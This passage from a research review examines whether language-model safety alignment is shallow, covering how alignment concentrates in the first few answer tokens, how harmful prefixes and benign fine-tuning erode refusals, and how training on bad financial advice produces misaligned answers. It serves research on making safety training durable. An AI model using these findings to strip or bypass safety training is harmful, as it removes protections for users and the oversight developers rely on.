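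Training on only 40 examples of sound financial advice removed most of the misaligned answers, and they did not return when Rao and colleagues trained the model on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from and may also teach a different style, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how easily training can undo a behavior.

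### How far into an answer the change reaches

The best-known evidence for shallow alignment concerns how far into a response alignment changes a model's predictions, and does not depend on weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their aligned versions on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and those of its aligned version at every token of the answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

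"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested whether pretrained models would refuse harmful requests if given the first few words of a refusal. Without those words, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and the Gemma model to 85.4%. When the response began with an opening such as "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the wording. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to teach them to start one.

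Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Making the first token very unlikely makes the product small, even if the second factor stays at 1. Human writers also rarely produce examples that start as a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. In RL, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it no longer generates the harmful openings after which it could learn to stop.

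*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. In SFT, the gradient for the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the pretrained model gives the later words of a refusal a probability of at least 1 − ε, there is little left to learn from them. The paper proves that the gradient of the model's predictions at such a position is at most a constant times √(2ε).

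The effect is real but smaller than the proof suggests. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of an answer, but only to around 0.5. The average signal, 1 − p, is therefore about half what it would be for a token with zero probability. At ε = 0.5, the proof's bound is also looser than one that holds for any probability distribution. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes another cause, that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. This would apply to any training on text, so it cannot explain why safety training in particular should be shallow.

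Later experiments have shown that how far into a response alignment changes a model's behavior depends on the training data and method. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on 256 examples in which an answer began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. This substantially increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the model went on to give a harmful answer in 42% to 57% of cases before this training and in 3% to 5% afterwards. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

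Preference training can also affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO. At token positions 20 to 100, a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. Its divergence from the model without this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This fading is harmless as long as the decision is right, so a weak effect on later tokens is not always a flaw.

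A model's internal representations may also differ from what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal states separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strong only when the researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the tokens the model has just written. Deep into an answer, the model may therefore still have information about harm that it does not use to choose the next word. This is evidence against the idea that an aligned model cannot detect harm after the first few tokens. Running the same test on the pretrained model would show whether safety training created the signal or it was already there.

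None of these experiments links the size of the weight update to how far into an answer alignment reaches. Training on a few hundred examples of answers that had already gone wrong extended that reach considerably, so a short reach does not imply that a much larger update was necessary.

### How a few changed tokens can redirect an answer

Reasoning RL is a useful comparison because developers want it to change the model substantially and can measure whether it does. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the pretrained Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one using the DAPO algorithm and one from the SimpleRL project. It measured how much each RL model's predictions differed from the pretrained model's at each token of the RL model's answers to AIME problems. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for SimpleRL. SFT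 on the same pretrained model changed the predictions at many more positions.

The differences were largest near the start of an answer, dropped in the middle and rose slightly at the end. Early concentration is therefore not unique to safety training. Any two models may agree more once an answer is well under way, so a similar comparison would make Qi and colleagues' measurements easier to interpret.

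Meng and colleagues then tested how much the changed positions matter. While one model wrote an answer, they let the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| RL model | Which tokens they swapped in | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into the pretrained model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
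| SimpleRL | Pretrained tokens into the RL model's answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into the pretrained model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained tokens into the RL model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a small share of tokens was enough to add or remove nearly all of the benefit of RL. This does not mean that 38 tokens contain everything the model learned, because the researchers had to run both models at every position to find which tokens to change. The choice of positions therefore also depended on the RL model.

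The RL models mostly chose tokens that the pretrained model already ranked highly. Even where the two models' predictions differed greatly, the RL model's top token was among the pretrained model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This supports the view that RL reorders existing options. But many small changes in token probabilities can together produce an answer that the pretrained model would almost never write. If it gave each of 38 tokens a 20% chance, it would choose all of them about once in 4 × 10²⁶ attempts. The pretrained model still solved 8% of problems, because other wordings can also lead to a right answer.

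RL can also teach a model new behavior if the reward gives enough guidance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a particular movie quote. When they rewarded only the complete quote, Qwen2-7B learned it from an initial probability of about 3.5%, but Qwen3-1.7B failed from about 0.5%. Models that they had first trained to avoid the quote also failed. They found that with a reward for partial matches, RL could teach a model to do things it would almost never have done before. The claim that post-training leaves the underlying model unaltered is therefore more plausible when the reward only marks whole answers right or wrong.

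### Resistance to further training

Several research groups have shown that small weight changes can weaken a model's safety behavior. Even training for an unrelated, harmless purpose can do this, though the effect varies greatly between models. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat and an aligned Gemma model on three ordinary tasks, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers. Their constrained version of SFT penalized changes to the model's predictions at the first five tokens much more heavily than changes at later tokens.

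| Model | Training task | Harmful answers before | After ordinary SFT | After constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Summarizing chats | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| | Writing database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| | Grade-school math | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B IT | Summarizing chats | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| | Writing database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | Grade-school math | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

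The Llama results suggest that how far safety training reaches into a response is related to how well it resists fine-tuning, since protecting the first few tokens preserved most of the model's safety. The model's scores on the new tasks stayed close to those from ordinary SFT, except in math, where it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%. But safety training with a short reach is not always easy to undo. It was also concentrated in the first few tokens in Gemma models, and ordinary SFT hardly affected their safety.

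Ji and colleagues propose a more general reason for low resistance, which they call elasticity. In their theory, a model divides its limited capacity between datasets roughly in proportion to their size. Training on a small amount of new data then worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there were a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the model learned from all the data at once, but real models learn alignment after pretraining, and the order may matter as much as the amounts.

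Their first experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier state of training more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three checkpoints during SFT and had each one write answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers, in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202, though in another case they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two losses are measured on different texts, however, and one text may be easier to predict than the other. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would make the comparison fairer.

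The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but dropped faster and ended up more negative. Safety training followed the same pattern. The drop was also steeper at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A higher starting point would partly explain a faster drop, but not why the models ended up lower.

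If elasticity is right, it undermines the argument that small updates imply fragile alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the faster drop to deeper alignment moving the model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger pull back. On that account, a small update should be more durable than a large one.

### A test that could decide between the two readings

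The best case that alignment is shallow combines several kinds of evidence other than sparsity. A rank-one adapter can teach a reasoning model to refuse. A pretrained model can complete a refusal that has been started for it, and standard safety training mostly changes how responses begin. In at least one widely used model, training on harmless tasks made it give some harmful answers again. Together, these results make it likely that some models' refusals depend on a simple mechanism that later training can change by accident.

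Small weight updates do not necessarily produce shallow changes in behavior. Reasoning RL changes the weights much less than SFT does, yet it can raise a model's score on hard math problems fivefold. Researchers have also extended the reach of safety training with a few hundred examples, and the directions that safety training uses overlap with those for general learning. Refusals may therefore be fragile because of what developers train on, not how far the weights move. This explains more of the evidence than update size does, because it accounts for the models and methods that hold up well. But nobody has yet tested it with update size held constant.

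Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Start from one pretrained model and train several versions until they refuse equally often. Give some versions updates of the same norm but different rank, and others updates of the same rank but different norm. Train some with examples of recovery from a bad start, and others without.
2. Train further versions in an unrelated habit, such as always answering in a certain format, with updates of the same norms.
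3. Give every version the same further training on harmless data, at several learning rates, and record how quickly each behavior fades.
4. Compare the cost of removing each behavior with the cost of teaching it to the pretrained model.

Versions with larger updates should keep their refusals longer if small updates make alignment fragile, and lose them sooner if elasticity dominates. If the training data matters most, versions trained on recovery examples should keep their refusals longest among versions with the same update norm. If refusals and the unrelated habit fade equally fast, safety is no shallower than anything else the model learns in post-training.

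Researchers would need to measure the norms in 32 bits, so that rounding does not hide part of the update. They should also report the KL divergence, because two updates of the same norm can have very different effects on the output. They should measure how much training a change takes in tokens and in the distance the weights move, because answer length made the number of examples a misleading measure in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

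Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a complementary measure for models with public weights. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that makes the model perform it. Researchers could compare this length for an unsafe task before and after safety training. The measure puts very different methods on the same scale. But a program can be just a prompt, so a low value could reflect weakness against clever prompts, even in a model whose safety survives further training well.
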